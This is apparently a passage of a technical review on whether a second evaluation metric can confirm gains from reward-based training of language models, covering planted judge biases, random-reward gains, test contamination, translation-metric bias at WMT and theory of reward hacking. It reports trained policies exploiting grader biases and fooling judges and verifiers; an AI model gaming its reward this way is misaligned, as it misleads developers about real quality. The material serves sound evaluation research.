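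Exploiting a bias could make the policy substantially worse. Medical training raised the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4 without a planted bias, but lowered it to 36.1 with the self-praise bonus. A second metric can fail to show this harm. After training on VerInstruct with the self-praise bonus, the IFBench score fell from 31.7 to 23.7, but the score on Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers, barely changed, from 10.3 to 10.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that the Arena-Hard judge favored some of the patterns the policy had learned.

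The planted bias is known exactly, but the score without the bonus still comes from a language model, Qwen3.5-27B, which can have other biases. The main experiments also used only one small policy.

### Model judges and human experts

The panel used by Mahmoud and colleagues has a similar limitation. The researchers compared the panel and both training graders with medical and science experts, using about 3,200 verdicts per subject on responses from older GPT-4 models. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, the panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3. GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2 and 80.1, about the same as the panel. The panel rejected 15–21% of the new credit that GPT-OSS-120B gave in medicine, but some of those rejections may therefore have been the panel's own mistakes.

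The panel members agreed on 95–97% of criteria in a separate test. The two tests used different responses and measures, but the high agreement could partly reflect shared faults. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), a policy with 8 billion parameters learned patterns that misled much stronger judges, which is a reason to worry about shared faults. Model judges can also disagree sharply. In the science comparisons from *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, one judge preferred the untrained model 1.2% of the time and the other 90.3%.

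Mahmoud and colleagues also trained only one policy per setting. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* used three runs per method, which makes it less likely that the medical reversal was an accident of one run. However, both studies used Qwen models and questions from RubricHub.

Human experts can grade single criteria or compare whole answers. For *ResidencyRL* (2026), clinicians did a blind comparison of a model trained in simulated consultations and the original Gemini 3.5 Flash on 97 cases. They preferred the trained model on every quality they assessed, which matched its higher rubric scores. Mahmoud and colleagues had experts grade only individual criteria, so the evidence that their trained model gave worse answers comes only from model judges.

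## Other reasons the second metric may rise or stay flat

A second metric can rise along with the reward even when the reward taught the model nothing. Some models, for example, gain more than 20 points on a mathematics test after training with rewards assigned by coin flip. A second metric can also lag behind the first for reasons other than the optimiser exploiting the first. In drug design, researchers took such a lag as a sign of exploitation, until another group found that the two metrics had disagreed before any optimisation.

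### Gains from random and wrong rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with GRPO. They kept the training problems and settings the same and changed only what earned a reward. Before training, the model solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH.

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
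| The correct answer | 29.1 points |
| The untrained model's most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| The most common answer, using only problems where it was wrong | 24.1 |
| A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Any final answer in a box | 13.8 |

The coin flips carried no information about mathematics, but rewarding the model by them produced almost three quarters of the gain that came from rewarding correct answers. A developer who saw a 21-point rise on MATH-500 after training with a new reward would probably have credited the reward.

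The effect depended heavily on the model. General-purpose Qwen2.5 models also improved when wrong answers were rewarded. OLMo2-7B improved only when correct answers were rewarded, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct only when correct or majority answers were. The effect also depended on the test. Rewarding correct answers worked clearly better on AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than the training data of every model in the study. The other rewards changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score there by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, on a test where each of the 30 problems is worth about 3.3 points.

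Shao and colleagues traced part of the gain to what they call code reasoning. Before training, 65% of the model's responses contained Python code. The model couldn't run the code, so it wrote out a predicted output instead. Responses with code were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Training with rewards assigned by coin flip raised the share with code to as much as 95.6%. If both accuracies had stayed the same, this shift would have added about ten percentage points, roughly half the gain.

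A prompt could produce much of the same effect. When the researchers made each response begin with "Let's solve this using Python", accuracy rose from 49.4% to 64.4% without any training. The same opening lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy by 21.6 points. But code can't be the whole explanation, because a reward for wrong answers worked just as well on MATH-500 when the researchers withheld it from every response that mentioned Python.

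Rewarding responses by coin flip can still favour some habits, even though it rewards and penalises every kind of response equally often. The first version of the paper left the exact mechanism open, but the February 2026 revision attributes it to clipping, the cap that GRPO places on each update. With the usual setting, an update gains nothing by raising a token's probability by more than a fifth. A token with a probability of 50% therefore reaches the cap at 60%. One with a probability of 85% would reach it at 102%, which is impossible, so the cap never limits it. On balance, this makes the model more likely to do what it already tends to do.

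### Test problems in the pretraining data

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suspected that the test was in Qwen's training data. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, they gave models the first 60% of each problem and counted how often a model completed the rest word for word.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC (an American competition) | 42.2% | 0% |
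| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 edition | 0% | 0% |

Qwen also gave the correct answer to 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems, most of which nobody could solve from the visible part. On LiveMathBench, which is newer than the model, it answered 2% correctly. This is strong evidence that MATH-500 problems were in Qwen's pretraining data, but it doesn't yet show that recall caused the gains from random rewards.

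To test that, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that generates arithmetic expressions with up to 20 steps. The answers are often long decimals that a model almost never gets exactly right, so they gave partial credit. If *a* is the model's answer and *b* the correct one, the reward is

$$r = 1 - \tfrac12\min(|a-b|,\,1) - \tfrac12\min\!\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|},\,1\right)$$

apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 such problems and tested it on 300 others. With correct rewards it improved steadily. With random rewards training was unstable and brought no reliable gain, and when the researchers inverted the reward, performance collapsed.

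The researchers conclude that leaked problems, rather than Qwen's strength in mathematics, explain the gains on MATH-500. But besides being newer than the MATH-500 problems, their test problems consist of pure calculation, use a reward that gives partial credit, and may benefit less from a habit such as code reasoning. To isolate the effect of leakage, an experiment would need new problems of the same kind as those in MATH-500.

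Part of the gain on MATH-500 also came from a low starting point. Qwen's base models had never learned the chat template, the standard markers for where a user's message begins and ends, and they did much worse with it than without it. Much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's apparent progress during training only brought it up to the accuracy the untrained model had without the template. This may also explain why the model's accuracy was so limited at first if it had already seen the problems, a question that *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) raises.

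### Random rewards on new problems

Later work has challenged both explanations. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) found that clipping affected no more than 0.2% of tokens when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards. They calculated that the rest of the update was at least 17 times as large as the part due to clipping. Accuracy often rose in their runs without clipping and could fall in runs with it. Shao and colleagues had found no robust gain without clipping, but they also described such runs as very unstable, so a handful of runs could easily support either view.

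The same paper reports gains from random rewards in a Llama model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions, so the effect is not limited to Qwen. The model's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, before a run without clipping broke down. This is weaker evidence against leakage, because the researchers note that both the original Llama and DeepSeek-R1 show signs of having seen MATH-500.

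They suggest instead that strong models benefit because they write few wrong answers that random rewards could reinforce. Suppose *n* of a group's *G* responses are correct. Random rewards then reduce the correct responses' total reward, measured relative to the group's mean, by an average of *n*(*G* − *n*)/*G*. With 16 responses, that is 4 when half are correct and about 0.9 when 15 are. This loss equals what the correct responses would have gained from an accurate reward, so random rewards don't push accuracy up on average. The argument may explain why strong models have smoother training curves, but not why they improve.

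*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that leakage isn't the whole explanation. It tested OLMo-2, whose developers published checkpoints from throughout its pretraining, on newly generated arithmetic word problems. At the end of ordinary pretraining, the model solved 2.5% of them. Training with correct rewards then added 79.5 percentage points on average, while random rewards added only 4.3. Soon after the developers switched to a curated mixture with more task-focused data, the model solved 13.5%, and random rewards added 26.8 points on average. The model can't have memorised these problems, but the curated data may have made it familiar with the type.

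The eight runs behind that average varied widely. Four reached between 59.0% and 77.5% and produced most of the gain. Across twelve checkpoints from this later stage, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to the gain of 26.8, and only three checkpoints gained more than ten points. This variation may be why Shao and colleagues found no benefit in the finished OLMo2-7B.

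In another experiment, Mao and colleagues trained two checkpoints on the same saved responses with the same random rewards. The later checkpoint gained 4.5 points on one set of responses and 13.7 on another, while the earlier one gained 0.6 and 2.9. Because the training material was identical, the difference must come from what each checkpoint could already do.

The researchers also replaced the training questions with random tokens. When the prompt still contained the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run exceeded 23%. The instruction evidently prompted a way of working that training could strengthen, even with no problem to solve. The researchers acknowledge that the model may only have learned to produce answers more reliably.

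Gupta and Joshi consider the cause unsettled because the studies they compare used different prompts, models and clipping settings. Whichever explanation is right, a large gain on a second metric doesn't prove that the improvement came from the reward.

### Bringing out an ability or adding one

If a model already solves a problem in one attempt out of fifty, training can make the solution routine without teaching anything new. A single attempt per problem can't separate these cases. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, therefore compared models before and after training with up to 1,024 attempts. Their measure, pass@*k*, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability *p*, then

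$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

Suppose a test has two problems. Before training, the model solves the first in 20% of attempts and the second in 2%. After training, it solves the first in 90% and never solves the second. Its average accuracy on a single attempt has risen from 11% to 45%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the untrained model would almost certainly solve both and the trained model only one.

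Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Trained models did better with one attempt, but the models they started from overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, the untrained version of a 32-billion-parameter model led the trained version by about nine points at 128 attempts. In one training run, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. By contrast, a model that learned from a stronger model's worked solutions stayed ahead at every number of attempts.

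A model given many attempts may also reach the right answer by guessing. To check for this, the researchers read each model's solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems it had solved, those with a success rate below 5%. The untrained model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the counts were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6, excluding one unclear case. These samples are small, but the programming results also suggest that the models were not just guessing, because a lucky guess is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests.

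Researchers still dispute whether reinforcement learning can ever do more. In the arithmetic experiment by Wu and colleagues, training with correct rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average score above the untrained model's best-of-sixteen score. The same was not true of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The Qwen result looks like a new ability, but the untrained models tested by Yue and colleagues often needed more than sixteen attempts to overtake the trained ones. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a curriculum, which controls the order or difficulty of the training problems, can take a model beyond its starting limits. Yue and colleagues tested models available in early 2025 and left open whether much more training would change the result.

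A model can also lose the ability to solve some problems while its average score stays stable. Gupta and Joshi's survey describes training that rewarded models for agreeing with their own majority answer. Across three models, 21.6% of problems became unsolvable and only 0.7% became newly solvable, while single-attempt accuracy stayed flat or rose.

A gain on a single attempt, such as from 11% to 45% correct, still benefits a person who asks a question once. It supports the claim that the model has become more reliable, but the claim that it can now solve problems it couldn't solve before needs the comparison with many attempts.

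### Two scorers that disagreed from the start

Chemists use programs that propose new molecules and improve them step by step towards a high score. The score often comes from a classifier that predicts whether a molecule will act on a particular protein. In *On Failure Modes of Molecule Generators and Optimizers*, Renz and colleagues (2019) added two control classifiers whose scores the generator never optimised. They split the known molecules in half, then trained the scoring classifier and the first control on one half and the second control on the other.

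During optimisation the reward kept rising, while the control scores lagged behind and sometimes fell. The obvious explanation was that optimisation had fitted the generator to quirks of one classifier that the others did not share. Renz and colleagues advised ending optimisation once the control scores stopped rising.

Langevin and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules*, reproduced the gap with three generators on data for three proteins, running each generator ten times. They then checked how the classifiers scored real molecules, using a tenth of the original data that they had kept out of the classifiers' training. Very few of those molecules had high scores, so the researchers enlarged the set tenfold with close chemical relatives.

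Molecules with a high reward score often had lower control scores here too. The classifiers had disagreed from the start, and the generator merely moved into the region where they disagreed. The researchers found that with more suitable classifiers, generated molecules scored well on both the reward and the controls.

Selection on a noisy score would produce a gap of this kind. Suppose existing molecules with a reward score of 0.9 have an average control score of 0.6. If a generator produces molecules with a reward score of 0.9 and a control score of 0.6, the gap is still 0.3, so it isn't evidence that the generator exploited anything. If their control score is only 0.4, the extra 0.2 needs another explanation. In both cases, a developer who trusted the 0.9 would expect too much from the molecules.

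The reply therefore shows that the generators weren't at fault in these experiments, but it doesn't show the same for the reward score. Nor does it show that exploitation never happens. *Evaluating AI-Generated Molecules for Drug Discovery* (2026) still warns that strong optimisation can push such scores into regions where they no longer reflect the chemist's aim. Every score in the dispute came from a classifier, so only laboratory tests could show which molecules were active.

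For language models, the slope between the two scores on the untrained policy's responses is a similar check. The responses with the highest rewards matter most, because training will produce more of them. The overall correlation can be high even if the two scores diverge on those responses.

### Five controls

The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends rewards unrelated to correctness as a standard control. Gupta and Joshi add a format-only reward and tests newer than the model to their list of what studies should report. Each of these controls addresses a different explanation, as do a better prompt and a check of how well the two metrics agree.

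| Control | What the developer compares | What it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Random reward | The real run and runs with the same settings but coin-flip rewards | The gain came from the training procedure and the model's existing habits, without any information from the reward |
| Format-only reward | The real run and a run that rewards only the required answer format | The model only learned to present its answers correctly |
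| Better-prompted base model | The trained model and the untrained one with the best prompt available | A prompt could have brought out the same performance |
| Freshly written items | Both models on new problems of the same kind and difficulty | The model recalled test problems or their answers |
| Agreement before training | The gap between the two metrics at high rewards, before and after | Training created a gap that was already there |

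The first four checks test whether a rise has another explanation, and the fifth tests whether a shortfall does. No check can replace another. For example, using new problems in the OLMo-2 experiments ruled out recall, but random rewards still produced large gains on those problems.

One random-reward run isn't enough, since half of Mao and colleagues' runs at their most responsive checkpoint ended without a large gain. Subtracting the control's gain from the real one can also mislead the developer, because the two runs may have improved in different ways. In *Spurious Rewards*, rewarding correct answers added 7.7 points more than rewarding by coin flip. With correct rewards, the model used code more at first, then less as it got better at reasoning in words, whereas with coin flips its use of code kept rising.

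A format-only run can also change more than a model's format. The 13.8-point gain on MATH-500 from one such run came with more code reasoning, and it disappeared when the researchers stopped rewarding responses that contained Python. In the small GSM8K experiment, rewarding only the tags made accuracy collapse. Researchers therefore need to measure the size of this control's effect on the model under test rather than rely on a figure from another study.

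The developer should put as much effort into prompting the untrained model as into training it, and should choose the prompt using separate problems. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a post by the same group, describes an irrelevant prompt that raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4% over the default. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a model said to reason better after training should at least beat its untrained version when that version is given a few worked examples. This comparison and the agreement check need no extra training run, so a developer who can afford only one run can do both.

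## How the second metric loses its value

A second metric that passes every check before training can still become less informative later. It may share errors with the rule used for training, developers may use it to choose which model to report, or they may start training on it. Shared errors are well documented in machine translation, where researchers regularly compare automatic scores with human ratings.

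### Related metrics in machine translation

Older translation metrics such as BLEU and chrF measure how much wording a translation shares with a human one. Newer ones such as COMET and MetricX are neural networks trained to predict human ratings. Developers also use the newer metrics to improve translations, by having a model write many translations of a sentence and using a metric to pick one. In *minimum Bayes risk decoding*, the metric compares each translation with all the others, and the one with the best average score is chosen. Like best-of-*n* selection, this leaves the model's weights unchanged.

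A metric tends to overrate translations chosen with it, so researchers often scored them with a different one. Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, tested whether this solves the problem. They generated 128 translations of each passage with Gemini 1.0 Pro and used various metrics to choose among them. The table shows average scores over 14 language pairs for greedy translations and for those chosen with MetricX-QE, a version of MetricX that needs no human reference translation.

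| Metric used for scoring | Greedy translation | Picked by MetricX-QE |
|---|---|---|
| MetricX-QE (lower is better) | 1.16 | 0.35 |
| MetricX (lower is better) | 1.58 | 0.90 |
| XCOMET-XXL | 82.3 | 84.4 |
| CometKiwi23-XXL | 76.8 | 78.3 |
| COMET22 | 85.2 | 84.4 |
| chrF | 57.2 | 49.3 |

Three neural metrics that were not used to pick the translations also show an improvement. But when people marked the errors in 400 passages for each of six language pairs, translations picked with a single metric were generally no better than those from greedy decoding. For English to Malayalam, the raters found the translations picked with MetricX-QE significantly worse, although other neural metrics had scored them as better.

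In one example, a Chinese seller says that an order will ship in the afternoon. Selecting translations with either MetricX or XCOMET-XXL produced a fluent English version that says the item is out of stock. CometKiwi23-XXL and COMET22 scored that version lower than the greedy translation, so their errors differed from those of the first two metrics. Kovacs and colleagues also tried choosing the translation with the best average rank across several metrics. One combination of metrics got the best human ratings overall and clearly beat greedy decoding.

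Earlier studies had found that people preferred translations picked by a single metric. The researchers suggest that older systems had more to gain in fluency, whereas modern ones are already fluent and lose accuracy instead. Only one person rated each translation, and all the translations came from one model.

Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to Mint*, write that switching metrics assumes the two metrics have nothing in common except their agreement with people. In the earlier covariance formula, this means Cov(*E*,*F*) is zero. They doubt the assumption holds in translation, because most neural metrics have similar designs and were trained on similar data.

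The damage depends on how developers use the metric. When Pombal and colleagues used metrics to filter training data, the model trained on data selected with a given metric scored best on that metric, but filtering improved scores on most metrics. Using a metric to pick individual translations made the scores diverge more. For English-to-Chinese translation, picking with COMET raised the COMET score from 87.2 to 88.4 and lowered chrF from 43.2 to 39.8. The fall in chrF doesn't prove that quality fell, since chrF is based on shared wording and can underrate a good translation that uses different words.

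The researchers also tested how well metrics reproduced human comparisons between a system that had used COMET to pick its translations and its competitors. On a scale where 1 is perfect, COMET reached 0.828, XCOMET 0.820 and MetricX 0.822, so switching to either of the other two would not have helped. The researchers' correction uses translations that no metric had picked to predict what COMET's score should be from several other metrics. It also reached 0.828 overall, and among the strongest systems it raised accuracy only from 0.678 to 0.685. Some variants did better, up to 0.866, but a developer would have to know in advance which one to use.

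### Automatic and human rankings at WMT

In 2025 the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) ranked systems with a combination of five neural metrics before people rated the best systems. When the organisers published this preliminary ranking, they warned that it might favour systems that use metrics to choose among their own translations.

The translation system Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic ranking for 15 of the 16 language pairs that people later rated, but in the human ratings it was statistically level with the top entry in only two. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, say that its training may explain the difference. Its developers had used GRPO with two rewards. One was a larger version of one of the five metrics used in the automatic ranking, and the other was a score from a language model prompted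 much like two of the other metrics.

The table compares it with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which did best overall in the human ratings. The automatic scale gives 1 to the best system and higher numbers to worse ones. Human scores run from 0 to 100.

| Translation from English to | Shy-hunyuan-MT, automatic | Shy-hunyuan-MT, human | Gemini, automatic | Gemini, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 1.0 | 88.2 | 4.0 | 83.8 |
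| Italian | 1.0 | 78.7 | 4.4 | 79.4 |
| Japanese | 1.0 | 79.9 | 2.5 | 85.8 |
| Estonian | 1.0 | 70.3 | 2.5 | 78.8 |
| Icelandic | 1.0 | 63.2 | 1.8 | 77.6 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 1.0 | 3.2 | 5.8 | 60.6 |

Shy-hunyuan-MT was still a strong system, beating Gemini in Chinese and winning the contest's restricted category in ten language pairs. The comparison also can't isolate the effect of the reward, because the two systems differ in many other ways. The score of 3.2 in Egyptian Arabic may have little to do with training on metrics. Kocmi and colleagues report that systems tended to write Modern Standard Arabic instead, an error that metrics with no information about the target language would probably miss. Metrics can therefore miss the same error even when no system has been trained to exploit it.

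Metrics can also become less reliable on new kinds of text. *Who Watches the Watchmen?* (2026) compared metrics with human judgements of translations about chemistry, a subject new to the metrics. The metrics' agreement with the human judgements was 0.78 to 0.83, compared with 0.96 among people.

The automatic ranking in 2025 also helped decide which systems people would rate, so a good system with low automatic scores could miss the human evaluation. Kocmi (2026) announced in *WMT26 General MT shared task* that people would rate every system in 2026, without selection by automatic metrics. The WMT (2026) task page also lists human evaluation as the method.

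### Choosing a checkpoint by the second metric

A developer who saves twenty checkpoints and reports the one with the best second-metric score has weakly optimised that metric. Choosing one of twenty uses at most 4.3 bits of information from the metric. By comparison, DeepSeek's run of 10,400 steps used rewards for more than five million responses.

Even this weak selection can inflate the score through luck, as with the twenty equally accurate versions described earlier. Suppose *H* candidates are equally good and their scores have independent errors. If a test has *n* items and the score on a single item has standard deviation σ, the winner's score will be too high by roughly

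$$\frac{\sigma\sqrt{2\ln H}}{\sqrt{n}}$$

When answers are either right or wrong and accuracy is near 50%, σ is about 0.5. With 20 candidates and 300 items, the formula gives about 7 points. The formula overestimates the effect when there are few candidates. The highest of 20 independent, normally distributed scores is on average 1.87 standard errors above the mean, which is about 5.4 points here.

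The inflation is usually smaller for checkpoints from one training run, because they answer the same items and make many of the same mistakes. Easy test items raise all the scores together without affecting which checkpoint wins, so only the part of the error that differs between checkpoints matters. If every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, the inflation shrinks by a factor of √(1 − ρ). With a correlation of 0.8, the 5.4 points become 2.4. The inflation is also smaller if one checkpoint really is much better than the rest, since luck then has less influence on the choice.

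*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) deals with the same statistical problem, but its candidates are prompts rather than checkpoints. The researchers searched for good prompts for eleven models on mathematics and law questions, either at random or with DSPy, a prompt-optimisation tool. They then compared ways of reporting the result. The table shows how many percentage points above a common reference the results were for two of these ways.

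| Questions and search method | Best prompt, scored on the questions used to pick it | Best prompt, scored on other questions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, random search | 3.06 | 2.25 | 0.81 |
| Mathematics, DSPy | 1.43 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| Law, random search | 1.90 | 1.17 | 0.73 |
| Law, DSPy | 1.01 | 0.08 | 0.93 |

The first column overstates the inflation, because the reference is close to a plain average over all the shortlisted prompts, and a prompt that really is better should beat that average. The last column gives a better estimate, 0.7 to 0.9 points. This may still be slightly too high, because the second method picked each prompt using only half of the questions and so was more likely to choose a poor one.

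The simplest remedy is a separate final test. A developer with 600 items can use 300 to choose the checkpoint, then test it once on the other 300 and report that score. Scoring on 300 items instead of 600 raises the standard error from about 2.0 to 2.9 percentage points when accuracy is near 50%.

Using separate data for only part of the process may not help. In *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?*, Li (2026) studied rules for deciding whom to treat on a limited budget. Fitting the rule on one part of the data and evaluating it on another reduced the bias by 58–92% in eight simulated settings. When Li separated only the data for an auxiliary model and still fitted the rule on the evaluation data, the bias got worse.

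Developers often want to use a test more than once. In 2015 Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed a *reusable holdout*, in which developers can query the hidden items only through an algorithm. For each query, the algorithm compares the result on the visible items with the result on the hidden ones. If the two are close, it returns the visible result, which reveals very little about the hidden items. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the hidden result with random noise added. The threshold also contains noise, which makes it harder to infer the hidden data from the replies. After a set number of large differences, the developer has to collect new items.

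The guarantee assumes that the items are independent samples from the population of interest and that the developer never sees the hidden items directly. It protects against overfitting to those items, but not against errors in the metric, which would recur on new items. Ideally, a final test of the chosen checkpoint should use different items and a different scoring method.

### Adding the second metric to the reward

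Once a second metric has proved useful, developers have good reason to train on it. The WMT organisers included GEMBA-ESA, a prompt for scoring translations with a language model, partly to reduce the bias towards systems that use a metric to choose their translations. Kocmi and colleagues report that some participants used it as a reward model. GEMBA-ESA was therefore part of the rule those systems were trained on, and no longer a separate check on them. Similarly, IFBench stops testing unfamiliar constraints once a developer trains on them.

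The earlier model with normally distributed errors shows how this affects the score. Let the true quality *T* and the errors *E* and *F* be independent, each with variance 1. The table compares training on the rule's score *R* = *T* + *E* with training on the average of *R* and the second metric *M* = *T* + *F*.

| Reward | Rise in the reward | Rise in *M* | Real gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| *R* alone | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
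| Average of *R* and *M* | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |

The rise in *M* equals the real gain as long as *M* stays out of training. Once *M* is part of the reward, its rise overstates the gain by half, because training now also selects for *F*. A third metric with unrelated errors would again rise by 1, the real gain.

The combined reward is still better for training. If training raises each reward by one of its own standard deviations, the goal improves by 0.71 with *R* alone and by 0.82 with the average. This fits the human ratings reported by Kovacs and colleagues, which were best when several metrics were combined to make the choice. A developer may reasonably decide that a better reward is worth losing an evaluation metric, as long as another one remains.

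A developer can train on the second metric without adding it to the reward formula. If the second score falls, they might change the reward and retrain, repeating this until the score rises. It therefore helps to keep one measure in reserve, preferably the one whose errors are least like the reward's, such as ratings by people who had no part in the development.

### Why no metric can guarantee agreement

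Developers might hope to find a proxy that can never rise while the goal falls. In 2022 Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, proved that this is almost impossible. Let *J*<sub>1</sub>(π) and *J*<sub>2</sub>(π) be the average total rewards that a policy π earns under two reward functions. The pair is *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

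$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

A pair of rewards is hackable if moving from some policy π to another policy π′ improves one score and lowers the other. The theorem assumes a finite number of states and actions, with rewards that depend only on the current state and action. It covers any set of policies that contains an open set, meaning that the set contains some policy and every policy reached by a small enough change to its probabilities. If a pair is unhackable on such a set, either one reward gives every policy in the set the same value, or both rank the policies identically.

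The proof is simplest when a policy may choose at random between two others at the start and then follow the chosen one throughout. Suppose the pair is unhackable and neither reward is constant. One policy is then best under both rewards, and another is worst under both. Mixing these two in different proportions gives every value in between under each reward. Any other policy π therefore matches one mixture under the first reward and one under the second. If the two mixtures differ, a mixture halfway between them scores higher than π under one reward and lower under the other, which contradicts the assumption that the pair is unhackable. Each policy therefore matches the same mixture under both rewards, so the two rewards rank policies identically.

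A cleaning robot illustrates why the set of policies matters. Its owner cares equally about the attic, bedroom and kitchen, but the proxy counts only the attic and bedroom. If the robot always cleans a fixed set of rooms, the proxy never scores a worse set above a better one. This changes if the robot can act at random. Cleaning only the attic scores 1 on the proxy and is worth 1 to the owner. A policy that cleans the attic and kitchen with 90% probability, and otherwise cleans nothing, scores 0.9 but is worth 1.8, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher.

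Skalse and colleagues also proved that for any finite set of policies that don't all behave alike, every reward is unhackable with respect to another reward that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. The theorem applies to a developer choosing among twenty fixed checkpoints, but it doesn't guarantee that the developer's own metric is such a reward.

A language model with a limited response length fits the assumption of finite states and actions if the state includes the whole text so far. Its network can't represent every policy, so the policies it can represent may not contain an open set. The mixing argument still applies if the developer can send each request to one of two models at random.

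The theorem implies that any second metric can mislead unless it ranks policies exactly as the goal does. It also implies that a useful second metric must rank some policies in the opposite order from the trained rule. Otherwise the two would rank all policies identically, and the second would add nothing to the comparison. The definition is strict, however, because a pair of metrics counts as hackable even if training would almost never reach the policies that reveal the conflict. The researchers stress that hackability doesn't mean hacking will happen.

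### Stopping before the goal gets worse

If no proxy is completely safe, a developer can limit how far training follows it. Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, worked out when it is safe to continue. They describe a policy by a list η of how often it takes each action in each state, counting later steps less. If *R* is the list of rewards for the same actions and states, the policy's expected reward is the product η · *R*. Two rewards then correspond to two directions, and the angle between them measures how much they disagree. (The researchers first remove the parts of each reward that can't affect the ranking of policies.)

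Suppose the true reward lies within an angle θ of the proxy *R*<sub>1</sub>. Training should stop before the first step for which

$$\frac{J_1(\pi_{i+1})-J_1(\pi_i)}{\lVert \eta_{i+1}-\eta_i\rVert} < \sin\theta\,\lVert R_1\rVert$$

The left side is the proxy's increase per unit of distance the policy moves. At first, training can move straight in the proxy's direction. Later it reaches limits, since no action can have a negative frequency, and has to change direction. If the angle θ between the proxy and the true reward is 30°, a step within 60° of the proxy's direction can't lower the true reward, because the step is at most 90° from the true reward's direction. Such a step still raises the proxy at least half as fast as the best possible direction would.

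The researchers tested the rule in small simulated environments, such as grids and random networks of up to 512 states. Without the rule, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments. The rule prevented every such fall, but the policies lost on average between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment, because the rule stops training as soon as any reward within the angle could fall, even if the true reward would have kept rising.

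The guarantee depends on knowing an upper limit for θ, which can't be worked out from the trained rule alone. Karwowski and colleagues suggest that expert judgement could help estimate it. A second metric helps only if somebody also knows how far it is from the goal. If the metric is 20° from the trained rule and at most 15° from the goal, the rule is at most 35° from the goal. These angles and distances would be difficult to measure for a language model.

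A simpler method is to stop training when the second metric peaks. This requires no angle, but it prevents a decline in the second metric rather than in the goal. It also uses that metric to choose the checkpoint, so the reported score should come from a separate final test.

### Rare responses with extreme scores

Developers often penalise divergence from the starting model, hoping that a policy close to it will remain sensible. In 2024 Thomas Kwa and colleagues showed that this can fail if the reward's errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of an error larger than *t* shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of *t*. Some policies can then get an arbitrarily high average reward while diverging very little from the starting model and being no better than it.

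For example, suppose all responses are equally good, but the probability of a reward above *t* is 1/*t*² for every *t* above 1. The average reward is 2. One response in a million earns more than 1,000, and those responses earn 2,000 on average. If the policy raises their share to one in a thousand, the average reward doubles to about 4, while the KL divergence is only about 0.006. Choosing even rarer responses gives the same gain with less divergence.

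If the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, a weaker penalty does allow better policies. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested appeared to have light tails. A verifier that returns only 0 or 1 can't have heavy tails, but it can still accept bad answers, as one verifier did when a brace fooled it. The independence assumption also fails if the largest errors occur on particularly bad responses.

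A small divergence from the starting model therefore can't replace a second metric. In the example, a second metric between 0 and 1 could change by at most about a tenth of a percentage point, because only one response in a thousand is different. It would correctly stay nearly flat while the reward doubled. An unbounded metric with the same extreme errors could rise too. Capping both scores, or checking whether the median rises along with the mean, would reveal this kind of gain.

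### If every metric is a proxy

The second metric is also a proxy, and so is any third metric used to check it. Human ratings also need checking. After WMT25, a researcher re-examined some of the English-to-Serbian translations and found that raters had left obviously wrong words unmarked and had marked correct passages as errors. Some raters had marked every word as wrong only because the translation used the Latin script instead of Cyrillic.

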